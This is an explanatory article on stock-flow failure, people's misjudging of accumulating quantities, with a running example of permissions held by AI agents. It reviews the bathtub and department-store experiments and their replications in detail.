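# Stock-flow failure: how people misjudge what accumulates, and what that means for supervising AI-run processes

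## What are stocks and flows, and how does one follow from the other?

Stock-flow failure is the common error of misjudging a quantity that builds up over time when judging it from the rates at which things are added and removed. For example, a company might run AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. Each week, its administrators grant the agents fewer new permissions than the week before, but the number in force keeps rising because they revoke fewer than they grant.

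The term "stock-flow failure" comes from Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), who set out in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* to explain why people with years of mathematical training get accumulation problems wrong. Most of what follows needs only addition and subtraction. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) recalls that several reviewers of his textbook objected to its two chapters on stocks and flows as remedial calculus, and that many of his MIT students made the same complaint about his lectures.

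### The terms and their units

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as the water in a tub, the money in an account or the permissions in force. A flow is a rate that changes it. An inflow adds to the stock, an outflow subtracts from it, and the net flow is the inflow minus the outflow. The stock rises while the net flow is positive, falls while it is negative, and stays constant when inflow and outflow are equal.

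Units are a good way to tell stocks from flows. A stock is measured in litres, dollars or people, and its flows in the same unit per period, such as litres per second, dollars per month or people per minute. In *Stocks and Flows*, Sterman (2009) adds what he calls the snapshot test, in which the stocks are whatever one could still count if the scene were frozen. A satellite image can show roughly how much water a reservoir holds, but not whether the level is rising or falling.

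Epidemiologists call the number of people who have a disease its prevalence, which is a stock, and the rate of new cases its incidence, which is a flow. Sterman's chapter cites United Nations estimates that 33.4 million people were living with HIV at the end of 1998, with 5.8 million new infections and 2.5 million deaths a year. The net flow was therefore 3.3 million people a year. If new infections had halved to 2.9 million a year and deaths had stayed the same, the number of people living with HIV would still have grown by 400,000 a year.

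### The running total

One rule connects the flows to the stock:

new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow

Suppose the company in the opening case starts with 500 permissions in force. Over five weeks its administrators grant 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 new ones, and they revoke 40 every week. The total rises to 560, 610, 650, 680 and then 700. It has grown by 40% even though weekly grants have dropped by 40%. If grants keep falling by ten a week, the total reaches 710 in week six, stays there in week seven, when grants equal revocations, and starts to fall in week eight.

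For flows that vary continuously, the running total becomes an integral. Writing S for the stock, I for the inflow, O for the outflow and t₀ for the starting time:

S(T) = S(t₀) + ∫ (I − O) dt, taken from t₀ to T

To calculate the stock, one divides the time into slices so short that the flows barely change within each, multiplies the net flow in each slice by the slice's length, and adds the results to the starting amount. The units are consistent, since litres per second times seconds gives litres. Equivalently, the stock changes at a rate equal to the net flow, or dS/dt = I − O. The starting amount must be known separately because the flows determine only how much the stock has changed. Someone with a complete log of this year's grants and revocations still needs the count from 1 January to know the current total.

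### Two rules for reading graphs

A chart of inflow and outflow shows how the stock changes over time, according to two rules. The slope of the stock at any moment equals the net flow at that moment. The change in the stock between two moments equals the area between the inflow and outflow curves, counted as positive where inflow is higher and negative where outflow is higher.

*Graphical Integration Exercises Part Two* (Agatstein and Breierova, 1996), a set of MIT teaching notes, works through the example of a bathtub that starts empty while someone steadily closes the tap. The net flow falls in a straight line from 20 units per period to zero over 20 periods. The area under that line is a triangle, ½ × 20 × 20, so the tub ends up with 200 units. The water rises by 20 units a period at the start and by 15 at time 5, and it keeps rising until the flow reaches zero at time 20. By time 10,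 the tub already holds 150 units, because most of the area comes from the early periods, when the flow is fastest.

A stock can therefore move in the opposite direction from its net flow. *Bathtub Dynamics* (Booth Sweeney and Sterman, 2000) describes the four combinations. When the net flow is positive and rising, the stock rises faster and faster; when it is positive and falling, the stock rises more and more slowly. When the net flow is negative and falling, the stock drops faster and faster; when it is negative and rising, the stock drops more and more slowly. The stock changes direction only when the net flow crosses zero, which is where the inflow and outflow curves cross on a chart that shows both.

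### Twelve minutes in a department store

Cronin and colleagues built a small example that uses all of these ideas. It shows how many people enter and leave a store in each of twelve minutes, and readers have to work out when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. The last two columns below add the net flow and the running total relative to the number of people inside at the start.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | In store, relative to start |
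|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store is fullest at the end of minutes 6 and 7, with 12 more people than it started with, and emptiest at the end of minute 12, with 12 fewer. Readers can find these times without keeping a running total. More people enter than leave in each minute through minute 6, the numbers match in minute 7, and more people leave than enter from minute 8 on. The number inside therefore rises, holds steady for a minute, and then falls, so its low point must be at the start or the end. It is at the end, because the store gains 12 people before the peak and loses 24 after it. The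 problem doesn't give the starting number, which must be at least 12 but doesn't affect either answer.

Minutes 4 and 2 are both tempting but wrong answers for when the store is fullest. The most people, 14, enter in minute 4, but 12 leave in that minute, and the store still has three people to gain before it is fullest. Minute 2 has the largest net inflow, but by then the store has reached only half of its eventual gain. On a longer version of the task, 29% of the graduate students gave this kind of answer. Choosing minute 9 as the emptiest moment, because it has the largest net outflow, is a similar mistake. At the end of that minute, the store still holds one more person than it did at the start of the whole period.

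Ten people enter the store in both minute 2 and minute 11. The number inside rises by five in minute 2 and falls by five in minute 11 only because five people leave in minute 2 and fifteen leave in minute 11.

### Rising stocks, falling inflows and the exponential exception

When its inflow falls, a stock can keep rising, though more slowly, until the inflow no longer exceeds the outflow. Government debt is the standard example. The deficit is the yearly flow into the debt, so a shrinking deficit still adds to the debt, which falls only when the government runs a surplus. Sterman made the same argument about carbon dioxide in his 2002 lecture. Emissions at the time were roughly double the rate at which natural processes removed greenhouse gases from the atmosphere, so the gases would have kept building up even if emissions had held steady.

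People may expect a stock to look like its flow partly because in some familiar cases it does. Cronin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between the annual US federal deficit and the national debt from 1950 to 2005. Both had grown enormously, and compounding growth is the one pattern in which a net flow and its stock have the same shape. If the net flow is e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, the stock is e^(gt)/g, which is the same curve at a different scale.

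If a stock starts at 1 and its net flow doubles each period (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the stock doubles too (2, 4, 8, 16, 32). If the net flow then stays at 16, the stock keeps rising, to 48, 64 and 80. If the net flow instead halves each period, to 8, 4 and 2, the stock still rises, to 40, 44 and 46. Anyone who learned from the doubling periods that the stock and the net flow move together, an assumption Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic, would go wrong as soon as the trend changed.

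### Little's law

The running total needs a full record of both flows. Often there is a shortcut, which John Little proved in 1961 for queues and which carries his name. Over a long steady stretch,

average stock = average inflow × average residence time

where residence time is how long a unit stays in the stock before it leaves. Operations researchers write it L = λW. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the case of a student who receives 50 emails a day that need a reply and has 150 waiting on average. She takes three days to answer a message, and no one had to time a single reply to find that out. Their hospital example runs the other way: five births a day and an average stay of 2.5 days mean 12.5 mothers on the maternity ward. The ward needs more than 13 beds all the same, because the law gives the average and is silent about the peaks.

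To prove this, suppose a shop opens and closes empty, and over T hours its N customers spend a total of A customer-hours inside. The average number of people in the shop is A/T. The average visit lasts A/N hours, and customers arrive at a rate of N/T per hour. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average visit cancels N and leaves A/T, the average number in the shop. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains this physically by noting that a customer standing in line adds one to the count while also adding minutes to the total wait.

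The law requires few assumptions. Customers may arrive in bursts and leave in any order. Little shows that the equation is exact over any finite window, even one that begins and ends with people inside, provided one counts those already present as arrivals and includes only the time that falls within the window. But it is exact only after the fact, and using it to predict a stock means assuming that the inflow and the residence time will stay roughly as they are.

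If 50 permissions are granted each week and each stays in force for 20 weeks on average, the number in force settles at 1,000. Halving either the weekly grants or the average lifetime would bring that to 500. A standing permission is an access right that stays in force until someone revokes it or it expires, so without an expiry date its residence time has no built-in limit. If nobody ever revokes such permissions and they never expire, the stock grows with every grant and never reaches a steady level.

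### A stock that drains in proportion to its size

In the permission example the administrators revoked 40 a week however many there were. Many stocks behave differently, with an outflow that grows as the stock does. Coronado (1996), in *Beginner Modeling Exercises Section 4*, uses a sink under a leaking tap. Water runs in at 30 cubic centimetres a second and a tenth of whatever is in the sink drains away each second. The level settles where the two are equal. Calling the draining fraction k, that means inflow = k × stock, or

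settled stock = inflow ÷ k

which here is 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 cubic centimetres. It makes no difference where the sink starts. Below 300 less drains out than runs in and the level rises, and above 300 the reverse happens.

How quickly the stock approaches its settled level depends only on k. The net flow is k times the distance from that level, so the gap shrinks by the same proportion in every period. After time t, a fraction e^(−kt) of the gap remains. Siddiqi's 2011 MIT lecture slides, *System Dynamics*, list the share closed as 63% after 1/k periods, 87% after twice that and 95% after three times. A sink that starts at 500 and must fall by 200 to settle is at about 374 after ten seconds. (If the flow is calculated in one-second steps instead of continuously, the share closed by then is 65%, a difference that hardly matters when k is small.) Half the gap closes in about 0.7 ÷ k periods, which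 is seven seconds for this sink.

Siddiqi also notes that 1/k is the average time a unit spends in the stock. Inflow ÷ k is therefore Little's law again, with a residence time of ten seconds, which gives a stock of 30 × 10 = 300.

Someone who cuts the inflow to such a stock may wait a long time for the effect. Turning Coronado's tap down from 30 to 15 lowers the settled level to 150 at once, but a sink that was holding 300 still has about 205 in it ten seconds later. If the sink held only 100 when the tap was turned down, the water level would keep rising. The slower the drain, the longer the lag. If administrators retire 2% of an agent fleet's permissions each week, 1/k is 50 weeks, so after they halve the rate of new grants, the total takes about 50 weeks to move 63% of the way to its new level.

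## What did the bathtub tasks find?

Before 2000, many experiments had shown that people manage complex simulated systems badly, even with repeated trials and money at stake. The usual explanation was that such systems have more interacting parts than anyone can keep in mind. This assumes that people understand each part on its own. Booth Sweeney and Sterman tested that assumption by giving students one stock with one inflow and one outflow and asking them to draw how the stock would change.

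The students were taking an introductory system dynamics course at MIT's Sloan School of Management. System dynamics is the study of how stocks, flows and feedback make a system behave over time. Most were MBA students, and between 11% and 16% of each group were in executive programmes, typically in mid-career. More than half had first degrees in engineering, computing, mathematics or science, and Sloan's graduate programmes require calculus for admission. The students had about ten minutes per session, were neither paid nor graded, and did the tasks before the course covered stocks and flows.

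### Two cover stories, two patterns of inflow

Some students got a picture of a bathtub, with water running in from a tap and out through a drain. Others got a company's cash balance, with receipts coming in and expenditures going out. Both versions used the same numbers. Each sheet had a graph of the two flows over 16 periods above a blank graph for the stock, which started at 100 litres or 100 dollars.

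In task 1, the square-wave task, the outflow is always 50. The inflow is 75 for four periods, then 25 for four, then 75 again, then 25. The net flow is therefore either +25 or −25, and the stock gains or loses 25 × 4 = 100 in each stretch. It climbs in a straight line from 100 to 200 by time 4, falls back to 100 by time 8 and then repeats, so the finished drawing looks like a letter M. (The worked solution in the conference paper puts the low inflow at 50. That is a misprint, since the same sentence puts the net flow at −25.)

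In task 2, the sawtooth task, the outflow is again 50, but the inflow falls steadily from 100 to 0 over four periods and rises back to 100 over the next four. The net flow starts at +50, reaches zero at time 2 and −50 at time 4, and returns to zero at time 6. Over the first two periods the stock gains the area of a triangle, ½ × 2 × 50 = 50, and rises from 100 to a peak of 150. It is back at 100 by time 4, reaches its low of 50 at time 6 and returns to 100 at time 8. The correct drawing is a smooth wave whose peaks and troughs come two periods after those of the inflow. For example, the stock falls by another 50 after the inflow reaches zero at time 4.

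### How the students scored

Booth Sweeney scored every drawing against a checklist, giving one point or none for each item. The checklist had seven items for the square-wave task and eight for the sawtooth task, where the steepest rise and the steepest fall were separate items.

| What the drawing had to show | Square wave (182 students) | Sawtooth (150 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock rises when inflow exceeds outflow | 80% | 47% |
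| Stock falls when outflow exceeds inflow | 80% | 44% |
| No sudden jumps in the stock | 89% | 99% |
| Peaks and troughs where the net flow crosses zero | 86% | 40% |
| Right shape in between (straight lines, or curves for the sawtooth) | 78% | 28% |
| Right slope | 66% | 47% (steepest rise), 45% (steepest fall) |
| Right amount gained or lost in each stretch | 63% | 37% |
| Average of all items | 77% | 48% |

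These figures come from the May 2000 conference paper. *Learning Bathtub Dynamics*, by Sterman, Stuntz and colleagues, collects reports by teachers who repeated the tasks. One teacher, who worked from the journal article published later in 2000, lists MIT scores that match the conference paper's on every item.

Scores fell from the first column to the second by 33 to 50 percentage points on direction, timing and shape, which need no calculation, and by only 19 to 26 points on slope and amounts, which do. Bad arithmetic therefore can't explain the drop. In the square-wave task, the inflow is high whenever the stock is rising and low whenever the stock is falling. In the sawtooth task, the inflow is falling for half of the time that the stock is rising, so students have to compare it with the outflow to tell whether the stock is rising or falling. Different classes took the two tasks, but their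 backgrounds were similar.

In the square-wave task, participants scored higher on average with the bathtub (83%) than with the cash balance (69%). In the sawtooth task, they scored slightly higher with the cash balance (51%) than with the bathtub (46%), but that difference is well within chance.

### How many got everything right?

The average score of 77% is higher than the share of students who solved the task, because some items are much easier than others. In the sawtooth task, a student who copied the inflow's zigzag onto the blank graph would still earn the point for having no jumps. The share of perfect drawings can't be higher than the score on the hardest item, which was 63% for the square wave and 28% for the sawtooth.

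One of the reports that Sterman and colleagues collected gives both average scores and the share of students who answered perfectly. At Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), an engineering college in Massachusetts, 49 undergraduates averaged 79% on the square wave task, and 31 of them (63%) answered it perfectly. A separate group of 31 students averaged 48% on the sawtooth task, and only 8 of them (26%) answered it perfectly.

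Later papers tend to cite the MIT study for the share of students who answered correctly, which Cronin and colleagues put at less than half. The item scores support this if the two tasks are pooled. Even if everyone who passed the hardest item also passed all the others, only about 157 of the 332 drawings (47%) would be perfect. For the square wave task alone, the scores don't show whether fewer than half of the students were correct, and at WPI the majority were.

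In *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, Cronin and Gonzalez (2007) cite the 2000 study for a more precise figure, that only 36% answered correctly. The conference paper doesn't include that figure, and Cronin and Gonzalez don't explain where they got it. It could be an unpublished count of perfect drawings, since it is below the 47% ceiling. Without that count, the item scores are safer to cite.

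### What the wrong drawings looked like

In the square-wave task, 11% of the students drew a stock that jumped. One drew it as a series of flat steps, high when the net flow was positive and low when it was negative. A bathtub like this would gain or lose water instantly, then hold steady even while the tap ran faster than the drain. Another student drew the stock falling during every interval, even when the net flow was positive, and jumping back up between intervals. A third student wrote a correct formula (starting amount, plus inflow times time, minus outflow times time) but made several mistakes applying it and ended up with a stock that never fell.

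A few mistakes had more to do with the task's cover story than with accumulation. Some students assumed that the company received and paid out each week's money all at once at the end of the week, although the graph showed continuous flows. Booth Sweeney and Sterman call this spreadsheet thinking. Nearly all the students who made this mistake had the cash version.

The most common mistake in the sawtooth task was fairly mild. Students plotted the correct amounts at times 2, 4, 6 and so on, but joined the points with straight lines, as if the net flow were constant in between. In all, 72 of the 150 students (48%) drew a stock with sharp corners like those of the inflow. About 5% drew a wave that rose and fell twice as often as it should have, so that the tub was filling while more water was leaving than arriving.

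Knowing the mathematics didn't always help. One student tried to solve the sawtooth task by integration and wrote 100t − 12.5t² for the first four periods. The correct expression is 100 + 50t − 12.5t², so the student had left out both the outflow and the water already in the tub. The student then drew the stock falling over the next four periods, which is impossible without the outflow the formula had left out. Another student, who had a PhD in physics, correctly wrote in the margin that the flow is the derivative of the stock, the stock is the integral of the flow, and the net flow is inflow minus outflow, but the curve drawn underneath bore no relation to the correct answer.

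### A factory with a four-week delay

In the third task, the manufacturing case, students had to work out a flow as well as a stock. A factory keeps 50,000 units in its warehouse and both makes and ships 10,000 a week. In week 5, orders jump without warning to 11,000 a week and stay there. The factory has plenty of capacity, but it needs four weeks to change its production. Students had to sketch how production would change, and about half also got a blank graph for the inventory.

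For four weeks the factory ships 1,000 units a week more than it makes, so the inventory drops by 4,000 to 46,000. Raising production to 11,000 units a week would stop the loss but leave the inventory at 46,000. To return it to 50,000, which the instructions describe as the firm's target, the factory has to make more than 11,000 a week for a while. It could make 12,000 a week for four weeks or 13,000 for two. Any pattern works as long as the extra production adds up to 4,000 units, a requirement that Booth Sweeney and Sterman call conservation of material.

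The 225 students scored 41% on average. Only 44% drew production overshooting the new order rate, and the typical wrong answer was a line that rose after a delay to 11,000 and stopped there. Conservation of material was violated by 89% of students, most by drawing no overshoot and the rest by drawing one of the wrong size. One student's overshoot came to about 45,000 units, more than ten times what the warehouse had lost. Of those who also drew the inventory, 68% had it falling at first, but 90% drew an inventory line that contradicted their own production line. The 90% figure doesn't depend on how students understood the factory, because it measures only whether the stock they drew follows from the flows they drew.

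Booth Sweeney and Sterman had expected the blank inventory graph to help students by making them think about the warehouse. Students who got the graph did worse, and only 23% of them drew the overshoot, compared with 63% of those who didn't get it. The students with the graph may have done worse because they had more to do in the same ten minutes.

Students who had played the beer game, a classroom exercise in running a supply chain, averaged 46% against 33% for the others. But production in that game typically swings up and down, and any drawing that swings will overshoot at some point and earn the mark for overshooting. One student drew such a line and wrote beside it, "Some sort of wild variation (this is the beer game, right?)". Players did not do significantly better than non-players on conservation of material or on matching the inventory to production, and they had no advantage in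 the bathtub tasks either.

### Did education make a difference?

For each task, Booth Sweeney and Sterman fitted a statistical model with eight background variables. Students from technical fields beat those from the social sciences in the square-wave task (p = 0.006), but field of study had no detectable effect in the other two tasks. Neither older students nor those with higher degrees did significantly better in any task. North Americans generally scored higher, but the difference was clear only in the square-wave task. Men outscored women on all three tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

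Testing eight variables on three tasks makes 24 tests, about one of which should be significant at the 5% level by chance. Three were significant: field of study and region of origin on the square wave task, and beer game experience in the manufacturing case. Booth Sweeney and Sterman conclude in the abstract of the journal article that performance did not vary systematically with education, age or national origin.

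That conclusion holds for a narrow group. Nearly everyone in the sample had taken calculus and 5% or fewer had a humanities degree, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of mathematical training. The results do suggest that a further degree or more years at work add little for people already at this level. The students' programme made no detectable difference in any of the tasks, so the mid-career executives were not noticeably better than the younger MBA students at reading flows.

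### Other students, older and younger

Florian Kapmeier gave the tasks to master's students at the University of Stuttgart and to MBA students at the Stuttgart Institute of Management and Technology. Kapmeier's *Findings From Four Years of Bathtub Dynamics at Higher Management Education Institutions* compares their results with MIT's. The table below adds results from WPI and two American schools. It shows average item scores, with the number of students in brackets.

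| Group | Square wave | Sawtooth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan | 77% (182) | 48% (150) | Booth Sweeney and Sterman |
| WPI undergraduates | 79% (49) | 48% (31) | Sterman and colleagues |
| University of Stuttgart, 2002–03 | 83% (32) | 52% (32) | Kapmeier |
| University of Stuttgart, 2003–04 | 83% (43) | 42% (43) | Kapmeier |
| Stuttgart Institute MBA students | 65% (22) | 34% (22) | Kapmeier |
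| Portland high school, calculus class A | 92% (30) | 67% (30) | Sterman and colleagues |
| Portland high school, calculus class B | 90% (16) | 56% (16) | Sterman and colleagues |
| Portland high school, advanced algebra | 69% (45) | 39% (45) | Sterman and colleagues |
| Carlisle eighth graders | 77% (46) | 47% (46) | Sterman and colleagues |

Every group did much worse on the sawtooth than on the square wave. The WPI students had as much time as they wanted and still scored almost the same as the MIT students, so the ten-minute limit is unlikely to explain the errors. Kapmeier cites a study by Günther Ossimitz in which 154 students averaged 42% on the square wave, lower than any square-wave score in the table.

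The Stuttgart university students did far better than MIT's on the factory task. Kapmeier's two university groups, almost none of whom had played the beer game, averaged 71% and 62%, compared with 33% for the MIT students who had never played it. In the 2003–04 group, 59% conserved material, compared with 5% of those MIT students. Kapmeier puts this down to the production management courses that German business students take early in their degree. If so, the training didn't carry over to other stocks, because the same groups did no better than MIT's on the sawtooth task. The MBA students at the Stuttgart Institute had all played the beer game but averaged about 30% on the factory task, though nearly 40% of them left the line for production unfinished or blank.

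Kapmeier also checked whether students who showed the stock rising at the right times in one bathtub task also did so in the other. The correlation was practically zero in the 2003–04 group and 0.27 in the 2002–03 group. The groups were small, and most students got this item right on the square wave, which leaves little room for a correlation. Still, the correlation would probably have been stronger if the students had been applying a rule they understood.

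The most surprising results came from eighth graders in Carlisle, Massachusetts, who were in their first year of algebra. Their averages (calculated here from their teachers' item counts) were within a point of the Sloan students'. On the sawtooth, more of them had the stock rising when it should (65%, compared with 47% at MIT) and falling when it should (74%, compared with 44%), but fewer got the amounts right (15%, compared with 37%). They came from the upper half of their year in mathematics, had built simple computer models of stocks and flows in class, and could earn extra credit for correct answers.

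In Portland, Oregon, both calculus classes beat the MIT students on both tasks, and the algebra class wasn't far behind. Diana Fisher, who ran the test, thinks this may be due to reforms in American mathematics teaching, since pupils now spend more time reading graphs of rates and totals than the MIT students probably had. The gap between the calculus and algebra classes also suggests that calculus helps, which the MIT sample could not have shown. But Fisher explained the shape of the flow graphs aloud beforehand and gave partial credit for drawings that were half right, and she warns that differences in marking alone could explain why her classes outscored the MIT students. Fisher, DiCarlo and colleagues (2015), in *Pre-College Student Understanding of Accumulations*, say that the school results attracted little attention because they were collected by teachers, not researchers.

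*Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class* (Jensen, 2005) tested 20 first-semester engineering students in Sweden on a set of related problems. They had up to two hours and received two cinema tickets for taking part. Eight of the ten who got the square-wave task solved it, compared with five of the ten who got a reversed version, which gave the stock and the outflow and asked for the inflow. Jensen had predicted that the reversed version would be harder because pupils rarely have to work backwards like this in Swedish textbooks. With ten students per version, though, the gap could easily be chance.

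All of these people were at school or university, and most were good at mathematics. Apart from the executives at Sloan, few were working managers, so the results don't necessarily apply to managers, let alone to the general public. Booth Sweeney and Sterman expected the public to do no better than their students. The school results make that less certain, because the less educated groups didn't always do worse.

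Reading the flow graphs may be part of the difficulty, at least for younger pupils. At a school in Vermont, two small groups aged roughly 12 to 15 took the square-wave task without an introduction, and only 2 of the 17 pupils had the stock rising at the right times. Their teachers then explained the wording and the flow graphs to two other groups before giving them the task, and 17 of those 22 pupils got it right. The teachers admit they may have given away part of the answer, and one of the groups they helped was slightly older.

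## Do easier tasks, familiar stories, effort or feedback remove the error?

People have to draw in the bathtub tasks, and a bad drawing can have several causes, but the department store task needs no drawing. The original version has a graph covering half an hour and four questions, which people answer by writing down a minute or ticking a box marked "can't be determined". Two questions are about flows (when the most people entered and when the most left), and two are about the stock (when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest).

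Cronin and colleagues gave it to 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT and some from Harvard. All had taken calculus, 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 40% already had a graduate degree. They had about ten minutes, and any answer within a minute of the right one counted as correct. On the two flow questions, 96% and 95% answered correctly. On the stock questions, 44% correctly identified the fullest minute and 17% ticked "can't be determined". For the emptiest minute, the figures were 31% and 25%.

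So nearly everyone could read the two curves. Half the students got the stock questions first, which made no difference. Finding the emptiest minute means comparing two areas on the graph. One is twice the size of the other, and all 12 MIT support staff the researchers asked correctly picked the larger one. The result also holds outside elite American universities. Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023), in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, gave the task to 90 students at an Indian technology institute. Before any teaching, between 93% and 100% answered the flow questions correctly, and between 16% and 20% answered the stock questions correctly.

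At MIT, the gap between scores on flow and stock questions was 52 points for the maximum and 64 for the minimum. If the whole gap came from, say, too many numbers, removing the numbers should close it. If they caused only part of it, removing them might raise scores by 10 or 20 points, which is hard to detect in small groups. With two groups of 30 people, the true difference must be about 35 points for a standard test to detect it four times out of five. Most of the experiments below could therefore show that a factor was not the whole cause, but few could show that it played no part.

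### Fewer numbers

The half-hour graph contains 60 data points, which may be more than people can handle in their heads. Cronin and Gonzalez shortened it to five minutes in some versions and 21 in others, and paid 71 students $5 each to work through two of these graphs. In one design, the lines for people entering and leaving rose in parallel, so the number in the store changed by the same amount every minute and the fullest and emptiest moments had to be at opposite ends. On the five-minute version, 37% found the fullest moment and 37% the emptiest. On the 21-minute version, 36% found the fullest and 42% the emptiest. When both lines rose to a peak and then fell, 36% answered each question correctly on the five-minute version, while 23% found the fullest moment and 31% the emptiest on the 21-minute version.

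Five pairs of small numbers can't overload many university students, but the parallel lines led many to answer "cannot be determined". This made up as many as 56% of answers to the stock questions, compared with about 11% in an earlier experiment with the half-hour graph. Cronin and Gonzalez think this is because both lines peaked in the same minute, and people realised that the store couldn't be fullest and emptiest at once. Some may also have thought they needed to know the starting number of people in the store. *Stock and Flow Failure*, a 2010 conference paper, reports that giving this number made people more accurate on the store task, mainly because fewer answered "cannot be determined". The missing number may partly explain the low scores on the simplest graph.

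Cronin and colleagues also tested the twelve-minute version shown earlier. Of 63 MIT students who saw it as a line graph, 52% found the fullest minute and 41% the emptiest. These scores were 8 and 10 points higher than with the half-hour graph, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.30 and 0.17), and the researchers concluded that the simpler task didn't help. The two groups came from classes in successive years, taught by the same instructor in the same room.

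This conclusion is probably too strong. Another 201 students in the later class saw the same twelve minutes in other formats, and the class as a whole scored 56% and 46%. Those scores are 12 and 15 points higher than with the half-hour graph, and the differences are unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02 and 0.002, calculated here). The later class also had fewer students with technical degrees. Some of the gain may come from the other formats, since students scored better with one of them than with the rest. A shorter task still probably helps a little, but about half the students got it wrong.

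### Bars, tables and text

Those formats were the main point of the experiment. If people fail because they can't interpret graphs, they should do better with a table or a written description. The researchers randomly gave each student one of four formats, with these results:

| Format | Students | Fullest minute right | Emptiest minute right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
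| Table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| Text | 59 | 47% | 42% |

Tables and text didn't help with the stock questions, and they made the flow questions harder. Only 76% of the students without a graph could say when the most people left, compared with 91% of those with one. These results are hard to reconcile with Cronin and Gonzalez's conclusion, from their own experiments, that the graph was the critical source of difficulty, at least if that means people would succeed with the numbers alone.

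Students did better with bars than with lines, by 17 points for the fullest minute (p = 0.07) and 14 for the emptiest (p = 0.16). Cronin and colleagues had predicted this, because a bar suits a count of separate people and a line suggests something continuous, like water. They call the support for their prediction weak at best. But with about 64 students per format, the experiment was more likely to miss a true gain of 15 points than to detect it, so it doesn't settle whether bars help.

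### A bank account, a bathtub and two cars

Few people think about how many customers are in a store, but most check their bank balance. Cronin and Gonzalez therefore relabelled the half-hour graph as money entering and leaving a checking account over 30 days. They gave 81 students either the store version or the bank version, and about 37% of each group found the maximum.

Cronin and colleagues tried two more stories with 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, water ran into and out of a bathtub. In the other, the lines showed the speeds of two cars travelling in the same direction, and the stock was the distance between them.

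| Story | Students | Maximum right | Minimum right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| Bathtub | 13 | 23% | 31% |
| Cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |

None of the differences was significant, but the groups were so small that significant differences were very unlikely. Together, the bathtub and car groups scored 9 percentage points higher than the store group on finding the maximum, with a 95% confidence interval (calculated here) from 17 points lower to 34 points higher. Even if a familiar story had doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%, this experiment would probably have missed it. The experiment does show that the bathtub story doesn't eliminate the error. Only three of the 13 students given that version found the maximum, which would be very unlikely if most people could solve it. In the earlier drawing tasks, people did better with the bathtub than with the cash balance on the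 square wave but not on the sawtooth.

*Managing our Debt* (Newell, Kary and colleagues, 2013) found a larger effect in Australia. Students saw a stock that rose and then levelled off, and were asked to complete the inflow that would produce it. For one group, the stock was carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. For another, it was the debt of someone who earned $40 a week and whose spending had climbed to $90. In both cases, the inflow has to fall until it equals the outflow. Only 2 of 25 students got this right with carbon dioxide, compared with 13 of 25 with debt. A third group got the carbon dioxide problem with advice to think of emissions as spending, and 7 of 25 solved it. The researchers tested the groups one after another over four months instead of assigning students at random, but the gap between 2 and 13 is too large to be due to chance.

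The students may have given the right answer without understanding why. Newell's group later replaced debt with savings as the rising stock, so that the right answer was to reduce earnings until they matched spending. The arithmetic was the same, but people did worse. Gonzalez, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues (2018), in *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control*, explain that people see debt as bad and want to cut spending, which happens to be correct, but see savings as good and want earnings to rise, which is wrong.

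Gonzalez and colleagues tested this idea on 399 people recruited online, who had to steady the blood sugar of an imaginary person with diabetes by setting the amount of either soda or insulin. In the first round, 17% to 21% of those setting insulin chose exactly the right amount, compared with 9% of those setting soda. Counting only exact answers is strict, so these percentages aren't comparable with those from the store task. When blood sugar was falling and the person needed more soda, participants set it an average of 61 units too low on a scale from 0 to 200. They seem to have treated soda as something to avoid even when it was the remedy. Having diabetes made no detectable difference, but only about 22 participants had it.

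### Medical students and medical problems

Doctors monitor stocks as part of their job. If a patient can't drink, for instance, they must balance the fluid going in through a drip against the fluid coming out as urine. In *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) put the half-hour graph into six stories, four of them medical. They compared 180 medical students with 180 students at another university in the same city, with about 30 from each group answering each version.

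| Story | Maximum: medical students | Maximum: others | Minimum: medical students | Minimum: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% | 27% | 13% |
| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% | 7% | 17% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% | 41% | 23% |
| People in a store | 69% | 27% | 59% | 27% |
| All six | 29% | 13% | 23% | 14% |

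The medical students did better overall, but their largest lead was on the store problem, where medical knowledge doesn't help. They had no detectable advantage on the bone, glucose or temperature problems. Students further into their training did no better than beginners. Brunstein and colleagues conclude that experience in a field does not strongly indicate who will avoid the error.

The study provides little evidence about practising doctors, because the medical students had on average only a year and a half of training. The two groups also took the test under different conditions. The medical students answered an emailed invitation and did it online without pay, while the others did it on paper in a student centre for a candy bar.

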